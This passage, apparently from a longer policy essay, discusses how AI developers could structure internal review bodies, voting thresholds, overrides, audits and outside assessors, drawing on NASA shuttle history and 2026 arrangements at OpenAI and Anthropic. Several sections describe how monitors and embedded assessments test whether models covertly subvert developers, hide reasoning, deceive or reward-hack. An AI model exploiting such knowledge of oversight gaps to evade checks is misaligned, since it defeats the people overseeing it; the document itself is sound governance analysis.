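The founders' choice of members matters for years, because existing members often choose their successors. If the chief executive picks the members, the company will trust them with its secrets, but they may hesitate to refuse a project favoured by the person who gave them their seats. A body that fills its own vacancies is more independent, though its members can end up choosing their friends. A workable compromise is to have non-executive directors nominate members and let existing members reject nominees.

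A company needs a way to remove a member who leaks secrets or stops attending. The charter can list those grounds, leave the decision to the other members, and rule out removal for how someone voted.

Members of Meta's board serve three-year terms and can be reappointed twice. A single long term removes the pressure to please whoever decides on reappointment, which OpenAI's advisory group faces every year. But it leaves a weak member in place, a real drawback in a field where knowledge dates quickly. Staggered terms add protection. If five members each serve one five-year term and one seat falls vacant each year, the company needs three years to replace a majority, whereas with one-year terms it could replace everyone within a year.

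Shares are a bigger problem than fees. If a member holds $2 million of the company's shares and refusing a release would reduce the company's value by 2%, the refusal would cost that member $40,000. Putting the shares in a blind trust doesn't help, because the member still gains when the price rises. The company could exchange an employee's shares for a fixed sum before the employee joins the body. If that is too expensive, the employee can give evidence to the body without voting.

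Axon paid its outside members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. That may be fair for a few days' work, but a serious review of a powerful model could take weeks. Higher pay attracts better people but also gives them more to lose by opposing the company. If the company deposits the whole term's fees in a separate account at the start, it can't withhold them after an unwelcome vote.

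Outside members have no career in the company to protect, but they know only what it shows them, whereas employees can tell when a report leaves something out. This is a good reason for the body to include both, and the way votes add up is another.

### Information, staff and money

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the evidence an auditor might want into four kinds: how the company is organised, its written procedures, how people behave in practice, and technical material such as logs, test results and model weights. The same list works for a review body. Reviewers who see only the organisation chart and the procedures can learn that a safeguard exists, but they need incident records and interviews with staff to learn whether it works.

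Technical material is the most useful for judging a model, but it is also the most dangerous if leaked. Reviewers can be given limited access to it. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, examined the private reasoning of two OpenAI models under limits on time and on how much it could request. A review body could work the same way and would rarely need a copy of the weights.

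Members also need staff who can check what they receive. Sahoo and colleagues' sample charter for a university veto committee specifies the membership, the votes needed, a 30-day deadline and publication of decisions, but it doesn't provide any staff or budget. Such a committee could have a strong veto but no way to find out when to use it.

NASA's experience shows why the source of a safety office's funding matters. After three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967, Congress required the agency to create separate safety offices, but their funding was tied to the programmes they oversaw. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority. NASA created a headquarters office without that authority. In 1990, Congress's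 auditors found that safety offices at the field centres still got most of their funds from the activities they were responsible for checking. NASA didn't centralise the funding then or later.

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the wing. NASA officials told investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this was not true in practice, and that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

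The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority with sole power to grant waivers (exceptions to technical standards). Board member Stephen Turcotte explained, as Warwick reported, that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

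The review body should decide which of an AI system's odd behaviours count as incidents. If the developer's product team decides, it controls what its reviewers will hear about. People who see the same problem repeatedly can also come to treat it as normal, as can happen with damage like the foam strikes on shuttle flights before the Columbia accident. The review body should also have a fixed budget for staff and for the computing its own tests require.

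### How many refusals should stop a step

A purely advisory body has advantages. Teams may speak more openly to people who can't block their work, and executives can't blame anyone else for the decision. Good advice can also change behaviour, as it did when ethicists advised doctors in intensive care. But advice fails in the case that matters most, when a chief executive badly wants to go ahead. It makes sense for the body's decisions to be binding on steps that could cause severe harm and advisory on the rest.

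If the body's decisions are binding, the company has to choose how many members must object to block a proposal. Suppose five reviewers vote independently. Each spots a real flaw 60% of the time and wrongly objects to a sound proposal 10% of the time. If one objection is enough, a flawed proposal gets through only when all five miss the flaw, so the body stops 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% of flawed proposals. It also stops 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of sound ones.

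| Refusals needed, out of five | Flawed proposals stopped | Sound proposals stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 41% |
| 2 | 91% | 8% |
| 3 (majority) | 68% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.05% |
| 5 | 8% | 0.001% |

Majority rule, which committees use for most decisions, lets almost a third of flawed proposals through here. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful it is to miss a flaw compared with stopping a sound proposal. Suppose that 50 in every 1,000 proposals are flawed. Letting one refusal stop a proposal, instead of requiring two, stops about four more flawed proposals and 312 more sound ones. The one-refusal rule is therefore worth having only if missing a flaw is at least 80 times as harmful as stopping a sound proposal. By the same method, majority rule is better than requiring two refusals only if missing a flaw is less than about six times as harmful.

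Requiring two refusals to block a decision is therefore a reasonable default. A single refusal is a suitable threshold for irreversible decisions, where the harm could be hundreds of times worse than a delay. Both thresholds assume that the company counts harm to outsiders.

The sample charter in Sahoo and colleagues requires five votes out of eight for a veto. With the same reviewers, that rule would stop 59% of flawed proposals, slightly fewer than one reviewer would stop alone. Requiring three votes out of eight would stop 95% of them and 4% of sound proposals. Sahoo and colleagues prefer the higher threshold because they worry that governments or other hostile groups might capture a veto and use it against legitimate research. They also propose other protections against this, including narrow triggers and an appeal, so the charter could probably use a lower threshold.

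### Shared blind spots

The table assumes the reviewers make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they trained at the same few companies and read the same test reports. Suppose all five reviewers miss the same 30% of flaws. To keep the average at 60%, each must spot six-sevenths of the remaining flaws.

If one refusal is enough to block a proposal, the five reviewers now stop 70% of flawed proposals instead of 99%. A single reviewer would stop 60%, so the other four add 10 percentage points rather than 39. Fifty reviewers of this kind would still stop only 70%. Majority rule stops 68%, about the same as before, so the voting rule hardly matters for catching flaws once the members share a large blind spot. The one-refusal rule would still stop 41% of sound proposals.

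Suppose an outsider replaces one of the five and spots 60% of all flaws, including those the others can't see. If one refusal is enough, the body stops 88% of flawed proposals. Under majority rule it stops 67%, so the change brings no benefit, because the other four outvote the outsider on the flaws that only the outsider noticed. A company that appoints one independent expert to a committee that decides by majority may gain little except publicity.

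Shared blind spots also make unanimous approval weaker evidence that a proposal is sound. If 5% of proposals are flawed, approval by all five reviewers lowers the chance of a flaw to about 0.1% when the reviewers are independent, but only to 2.6% with the shared blind spot. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a Talmudic rule under which an accused person went free if every judge voted guilty, because a court where no judge found anything in the accused's favour had stopped looking. An AI developer needn't reject every proposal that passes unanimously, but a year of unanimous approvals is a good reason to recruit a reviewer who thinks differently.

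The 30% figure is invented, and real reviewers talk to each other. A lone outsider may persuade the others or give in to them. Members can stay more independent if each writes down an initial view before the discussion.

### Overrides and the 2006 shuttle launch

Someone will eventually want to override a refusal, perhaps with good reason, since reviewers can misread a test and waiting can cause harm. US research rules nevertheless let hospital officials block a study but never approve one that the institutional review board (IRB) has refused. Anyone given the power to override a refusal will face the pressure that the review body was supposed to resist.

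After the Columbia accident, a group that checked NASA's response concluded that the agency had met the intent of the investigators' management recommendations, citing a new Independent Technical Authority, according to SpaceRef. In June 2006, three years after the accident, about 20 senior officials voted on whether the shuttle Discovery should fly, Kestenbaum (2006) reported. Two of them, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese, voted no. They were worried that 37 small foam ramps on the fuel tank could break off during launch.

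STS-121 was the first shuttle flight with a system that NASA had formally classed as an "unacceptable risk", according to Spaceflight Now. The agency's head, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. In *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained*, he argued that debris would not stop the crew from reaching orbit, where they could repair the shuttle, wait for a rescue flight or stay on the space station. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Explain Dissent Over Shuttle Launch* called the decision unprecedented.

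O'Connor and Scolese still wanted NASA to redesign the ramps before the flight, but they explained in *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (2006) that they believed the crew could return safely. According to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006), they added handwritten notes to the official readiness certificate saying that, because the crew could shelter in the station, they did not oppose Griffin's decision. Discovery flew that July and landed safely, though one safe landing can't settle whether the risk was worth taking.

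This override was handled well, because everyone knew who had objected and who had decided, and the reasons were in writing before the launch. It also shows that a new safety authority may not have the final say. Rosenbacke and colleagues use the final poll in Mission Control as their example of a system in which one "no" holds the launch, but at this earlier meeting the launch was approved despite two.

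The officials accepted the override because they feared losing the shuttle, not its crew. A company's rules could make a similar distinction, letting directors overrule a refusal if the likely loss falls on the company itself, such as an expensive failed training run, but not if it falls on people outside. The review body should also decide which kind of loss is at stake, since that would determine whether directors can overrule it.

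### Recorded dissent and protection from retaliation

A written dissent lets people check later who was right. Some companies will worry that a plaintiff could use it in court, and some members will write cautiously for the same reason. But having no written dissent is worse for honest decision-makers, because after an accident they could not show that they had considered the objection and had a reason to proceed.

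Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that the record name anyone who overrides a warning, and that the public version leave out the names of those who gave it. They compare this with the cord on a Toyota production line, which any worker may pull to stop production without being punished. The comparison is limited because a stopped production line usually restarts soon, while a refused release may mean a colleague loses a year's work.

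Sahoo and colleagues want explicit rules against retaliation and legal protection for people who refuse in good faith. They write that federal regulation already protects IRBs in this way, but a company that copied the HHS rules on membership and procedure would still have to add protection from dismissal.

Retaliation is hard to prove because there is nearly always another possible reason for a dismissal, as the dispute over OpenAI's three safety employees shows. A company can avoid some of these disputes by requiring its independent directors to approve any decision to dismiss, demote or cut the pay of someone who raised an objection in the previous two years. This might protect a few poor performers for a while, but that seems acceptable because managers could still remove them by giving the directors evidence.

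### Decision records

The October 2026 proposal by Rosenbacke and colleagues would have companies show in public who can say no. An acceptable answer needs four things:

- **A named owner.** This must be a person, and a committee or job title isn't enough.
- **A date.** The company states when the arrangement began or will begin.
- **A number.** Outsiders should be able to measure something, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
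- **A stop that someone has used or tested.** If neither has happened, the company admits it.

OpenAI's published rules would fail the first of these tests, because they refer to "the chief executive or a designee", which doesn't identify who decided on a particular model. OpenAI would also fail the test on the number of objections, because it doesn't publish how often its advisory group objects. The training pauses of 2026 would count as a stop the company has used.

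The company would also record each decision before acting on it. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the proposal and what they argued, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the step. Staff would add the outcome later. If the step caused harm, a review would judge whether the decision was reasonable on the evidence available at the time. Judging people only by results gives them bad incentives, as when a surgeon refuses the sickest patients to keep a low death rate.

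Records should begin well before a release, because earlier choices, such as which incidents to treat as minor and which tests to run, can make the release almost inevitable. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also register every AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) with an owner, a purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date. Without an expiry date, an agent can keep following an employee's instructions after that employee has left.

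Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. They also accept that the theories they cite don't establish that the measures will work. The proposal's best feature is that a company can try it alone without revealing technical secrets. A lazy company could fill in the forms after making up its mind, so when each entry was made matters more than its length.

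### Internal audit

A review body can't reliably judge its own performance. Many large companies already have an internal audit function, a team that checks whether the organisation's controls work and reports to the board of directors. Unlike a review body, it normally examines many decisions after they are made and has no power to block them. Internal auditors shouldn't sit on the review body, because they would be auditing their own work.

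Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which auditors could work in an AI company:

| Level | What auditors check | How quickly the findings go out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether dangerous-capability tests and refusals work | Fast |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and incident response | More slowly |
| Governance | Who decides, who can override and how concerns reach the board | Slowest |

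Auditing only one level can mislead. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had written policies for handling known security flaws, but staff hadn't fixed the flaw the attackers used. An audit of governance alone might have found no problems. Gomez and colleagues also cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case of staff not following documented procedures, although one of their two sources concerns a January 2024 incident, not the fatal crashes.

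A company can employ its auditors, hire an outside firm or do both. Employees can examine sensitive systems without sending data outside the company, but outsiders may not trust their conclusions. An outside firm looks more independent, but it takes longer to understand the company and may also sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. Safety staff who join the audit team should wait before auditing anything they helped to design.

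High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a yearly audit of model tests could be three models behind. They suggest yearly audits for governance, more frequent ones after serious incidents, and quick reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens. Automated checks could run continuously on things like access logs. But audits take safety staff's time, so at some point adding more would make the company less safe.

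The paper compares options but doesn't test them at an AI developer. The European Union's code of practice nonetheless already asks signatories to assign responsibility for checking that they manage severe risks adequately. Internal auditors are an obvious choice, and they could begin by reading every override.

### Objections

**The body will slow the company down.** Sahoo and colleagues expect a veto review to take 30 to 60 days, which they call modest for research that lasts years. For a company that releases a model every 110 days, that is roughly a quarter to half of the time between releases. A developer can reduce the delay by starting the review during training and by sending only listed steps to the body. Some delay will remain, and a rival may gain from it. The two-refusal rule would also stop about one sound proposal in 12, at least until the team answered the objections.

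The people who understand a new model best often built it or own shares in the company. They can be excluded from the vote and still present evidence and answer questions, as institutional review board members with conflicts of interest do. The body will sometimes misunderstand a technical point that an insider would have grasped, but having two employees among its members should make this less common.

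There is a serious danger that nobody will feel responsible for a decision, and an extra committee can make it worse. An executive might approve a weak proposal and rely on the committee to catch the problems, while the committee assumes that the executive has checked it. The remedy is to treat the committee's approval as permission only. A named executive must still decide to go ahead and sign the record, and can't cite that approval as the reason.

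**The board has a legal duty to run the company.** Directors can't simply hand their judgement to outsiders. Delaware law, under which many American companies are registered, puts the board in charge except where the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. This is a good reason to put the stop authority in the certificate or give it to a committee of directors. The board's duty would be a stronger objection if the body could order the company to do things, but a power to refuse a few listed steps leaves the directors in charge of everything else. The law differs between countries, so a company would need legal advice on the wording.

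### A short model charter

This charter is for a developer that wants binding review of its most dangerous steps. Three of the five members come from outside, and any one of them can refuse an irreversible decision. With independent reviewers of the same quality as before, that rule stops 96% of flawed irreversible proposals and 28% of sound ones. Stopping 28% of sound proposals is a lot, but such decisions should be rare, and a team can resubmit with better evidence.

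1. **Scope.** The body decides on every training run, internal use and release that meets a published trigger. Staff may add cases but not remove them. Nobody needs the body's approval to stop, delay or restrict a model.
2. **Legal basis.** The company's certificate of incorporation gives the body stop authority. The company announces any change to this charter 90 days before it takes effect.
3. **Members.** The body has two employees from outside the product teams and three outsiders with different backgrounds. Independent directors nominate members, and the existing members may reject a nominee.
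4. **Terms.** Each member serves one five-year term, and one seat falls vacant each year. The other four members may unanimously remove someone for misconduct or repeated absence, but never for a vote.
5. **Money.** Members hold no shares in the company and receive no bonus. The company deposits their fees for the full term, and two years of the body's budget, in a separate account.
6. **Information.** The body may read any relevant record, question any employee and order tests. A step can't proceed while the company withholds something the body has asked for.
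7. **Voting.** Four members, including two outsiders, must take part. Each writes a first view before the discussion. Two refusals stop a step, and one outsider's refusal stops an irreversible decision.
8. **Time.** The body answers within 20 working days of receiving a complete file. If it is late, a reversible step may go ahead, but an irreversible one must wait.
9. **Appeal.** A team may resubmit a refused step with new evidence or a real change. Independent directors may send a case back because of a factual or procedural error, but they may not approve it themselves. The body re-examines each refusal after a year.
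10. **Override.** The full board of directors may overrule a refusal only if the body agrees that the likely loss falls on the company alone. The directors sign their reasons before the step.
11. **Record.** A named executive owns each decision to proceed. The company records the evidence, challenges, votes and dissents beforehand, and publishes yearly how many proposals changed or stopped.
12. **Protection.** For two years after a member or employee objects, only the independent directors may approve that person's dismissal, demotion or pay cut.
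13. **Checks.** Internal auditors examine the body every year. Twice a year, the company tests whether a refusal actually stops work.

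## Outside checks on an internal body

A developer could adopt the model charter in full and still be unable to prove to outsiders that it complies. Its review body might announce that it refused three proposals last year, but readers would have only the company's word that the body saw every proposal it should have and that nobody pressured its members. Someone who doesn't work for the company has to check such statements against the records behind them.

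In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had investigated the Hugging Face incident, also read a private version. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article about METR's findings, the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true one could plausibly exceed two. Both versions may have been honest, but readers of the public one couldn't have known how close the estimate was to a doubling, and Anthropic's own reviewers had no obvious reason to tell them.

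### Four checks, from weakest to strongest

| Check | What an outsider can establish | What the outsider can do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Published decisions | Whether the company's statements fit each other and later events | Criticise |
| External audit | Whether staff followed the written rules in the cases examined | Issue a critical report |
| Embedded assessors | Whether models, safeguards and staff behave as the company claims | Warn the company and, within agreed limits, the public |
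| Supervisor with stop authority | The same, with a legal right to the records | Order the company to change or stop |

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer with agreed access to its systems. The table orders the checks on the assumption that each is done well, but a thorough audit can reveal more than an embedded assessment with a narrow remit.

Published decisions are the weakest check because the company chooses what to publish, but they give the stronger checks something to test. METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. One problem was a survey of how staff used the company's model, which METR could criticize only because Anthropic had written its reasoning down. METR thought the survey was too small and too coarsely worded to reveal much about the overall risk.

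An audit also needs a standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that AI safety has one yet. Companies don't usually make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Whether passing a developer's tests makes a model safe is a scientific question, and Cotra wants the evidence made public so that other researchers can debate it.

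### OpenAI's first embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements with four organisations that the company announced on 16 November 2026. The organisations' first assessments focus on models during training and internal use.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff it may interview |
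| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers placed inside OpenAI | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, with a second assessment under negotiation | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks on site | It can't publish results about models used only internally |

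Apollo's assessment is the easiest to follow because it tests four specific claims. According to quotations in the newsletter thezvi, the claims are that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that demanding tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. The last claim supports the two before it, since a model that can hide its reasoning might also pass the tests and go unnoticed during internal use. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims, and both will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess.

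Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task) among the behaviors OpenAI's tests should catch. Transluce is therefore checking the tests, while METR looks for failures that the tests and monitors may have missed in a real training run and sets its own priorities within that run.

Goodfire fits the role of outside check least well. It will help OpenAI's researchers debug their training runs, which is useful, but thezvi thinks this looks like contracting. The newsletter also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire still has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might want to buy it.

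The terms of an outside assessment matter as much as its subjects. Assessors can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each assessment needs. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo if sharing it is technically infeasible or poses security risks, or to protect intellectual property. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

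Anything Apollo learns from staff is subject to a further condition, called attestation. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo may publish this if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. Attestation keeps rumours out of the report, but an engineer who knows the company will hear about a remark before the public does may decide not to make it.

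OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect what readers can judge. These terms are better than those of a pilot that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, ran at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The two evaluators couldn't independently disclose OpenAI's redactions, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

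OpenAI's protocols also provide for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which normally stop people from moving straight between an evaluator and the company it evaluates. Assessors must allow time for problems to be fixed before they publish. OpenAI had already included this in September among its seven principles for outside assessment, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is normal for a security flaw, because attackers could exploit the flaw if they read about it before it was fixed. It is harder to justify for a finding that the company ignored its own rules, because attackers could not use that finding against a system.

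### The promise of employee-like access

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, wrote that he had watched outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access, and that no colleague he asked had a good answer for why negotiations were needed given Altman's promise.

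OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

Ahmad's description may well be accurate, but the assessors still don't have the access an employee has. An employee can follow a hunch into an unexpected part of the company, whereas these assessors first agree on a subject and then receive materials for it. They will probably miss the most serious problem if it lies outside that subject. Limiting access at first is reasonable, since an outsider who reads everything could take trade secrets to a rival. But OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the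 voluntary White House Accord, and thezvi points out that the announcement didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. This is the largest gap for anyone who wants to know whether the company's internal review works. An assessor could find a dangerous tendency in a model without learning whether the Safety Advisory Group had objected to its release or what leadership did next. Transluce may come closest to filling this gap, because it and OpenAI intend to hold an eight-week follow-up in early 2027 that would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

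### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic, which made the commitment before OpenAI, announced its own arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. The inclusion of practices is important because it lets METR examine how the company makes its decisions. Anthropic can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

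UA.News' *Anthropic відкрила шістьом дослідникам METR доступ рівня співробітників* reported that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. A quite different rule applies to OpenAI employees who aren't on Apollo's approved list.

Anthropic doesn't give every evaluator these terms and is developing three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Only METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they examine.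 But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, as OpenAI does, and Reuters reported that both companies initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research

On 5 November, METR published the most revealing outside study of a developer so far. The investigation began before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on Anthropic's training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It wanted to know how much faster the company was improving its models, and how much of the speedup was due to AI.

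According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the 12 months after October 2025, the company therefore made about 23 months' worth of progress at the old rate, with a range of 18 to 34 months. METR was confident that faster growth in training computing wasn't the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but called that figure very uncertain.

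An outsider was useful here partly because the insiders' impressions were so different. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, because employees had put little thought into them and a company doesn't speed up as much as its workers do. For example, an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

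The estimate of a doubling may exaggerate real improvement because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Chan and Huamani mention disagreements within METR's team in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress over the next year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

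METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't examine it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would give other developers a plan for going faster.

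McCandlish's argument is strong here because evidence of the danger also shows how to create it. But accepting the argument leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for such work and is funded by donations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. A second independent team could reduce that reliance by reading the unredacted evidence and publishing only whether it agrees with METR, which would reveal nothing useful to competitors.

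METR published a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the same day. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the study and thought that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR could publish this opinion, but it couldn't make Anthropic act on it.

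### An evaluator is not a supervisor

Anthropic compared its arrangement with banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits how examiners gather information but is less apt for what happens after they find something.

A bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave. In the United States, national banks must pay the fees that fund their supervisor, so a bank that dislikes a finding can't cut the supervisor's budget. METR, which is funded by donors, has similar financial independence. But its access depends on an agreement that the company could decline to renew.

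Bank supervisors can also escalate. They usually begin with a private list of problems and a deadline. If the bank doesn't fix them, the supervisor can issue a formal order, impose fines, remove managers, restrict the bank's business and, as a last resort, help to close it. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its existing size, after employees opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The limit lasted until 2025. An embedded assessor can give a private warning or issue a public report, but has few options in between.

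Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that different parties hold the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and that no structure connects them. They propose building that connection in stages. A company first publishes who can stop what, then signs a contract that lets an outsider stop it, and eventually a law makes the arrangement binding. They note that banking supervision also began by agreement among the banks.

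An invented example shows why authority matters as well as access. Suppose an assessor's access covers half of a company's serious problems, the assessor spots 60% of those, and the company acts on half of the warnings. The company then fixes

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 15%

of its serious problems. If access widens to cover 90% of the problems, the share rises to 27%. If access stays narrow but the assessor can order a fix, it rises to 30%. With both, it is 54%. The dispute over "employee-like access" concerns only one of these factors, and on these figures the other is worth slightly more.

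The number of assessors matters too. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", and that they would spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. He works in an industry that sells such reviews, but he is probably right about the workload. METR and its partner had only six days on site to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

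### The case against giving outsiders a stop

The best argument against letting an outside body order a stop is that nobody yet knows reliably when to order one. A bank examiner can compare a bank's capital with a required ratio. But if Cotra is right that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, an order to stop a training run would rest on a judgement that the company couldn't test and the supervisor couldn't fully explain. METR's own staff disagreed about how to read the evidence from Anthropic, and ordering a stop would have meant making a decision worth a great deal of money despite that disagreement.

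Legitimacy is another difficulty. A nonprofit answers to its donors and its board, and no voter chose it to decide how fast an industry may move. A government agency has a better claim, but ministers could use its power to punish a company they dislike or protect one they favour. A stop that binds one developer may also let another take the lead. A national law would prevent this within one country but not between countries.

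Authority to halt projects could also make the outsider's other work harder. Engineers who speak freely to an evaluator may become careful when the same person can halt their project. Executives may start to assume that the outsider approves of any project they haven't stopped. An outsider with authority may also fail to use it. Before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, Federal Reserve examiners had found many of its weaknesses, but by the Fed's own account they didn't press the bank hard enough to fix them.

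These objections are strong against a general power to intervene but much weaker against a narrow one. A law could let a supervisor delay only listed irreversible steps, such as publishing a model's weights, for perhaps 30 days. After that, the supervisor would have to persuade a court or let the company proceed, so a mistaken delay would set the company back by a month. Stock exchanges limit discretion further by halting trading when prices move past a level fixed in advance. A developer and its supervisor could likewise agree beforehand on which test results would trigger a delay, which would leave less to argue about when the results came in.

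### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies that develop very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and describe in it their internal governance and use of outside assessors. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and send it summaries of the risks they see in their internal use of models. They must give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a serious public danger, even if the company has broken no law. It doesn't require an internal body with a veto, and a company may comply without giving any outsider access.

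Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The code asks signatories to assign responsibility for overseeing these risks, for example to a board committee, and to have independent outsiders test their models. It makes exceptions to outside testing for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator.

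The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties a year later, in August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. This makes the Commission the closest thing there is to an outside supervisor with stop authority over AI models. Its powers concern models on the European market, so they are much better suited to checking a release than a training run. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

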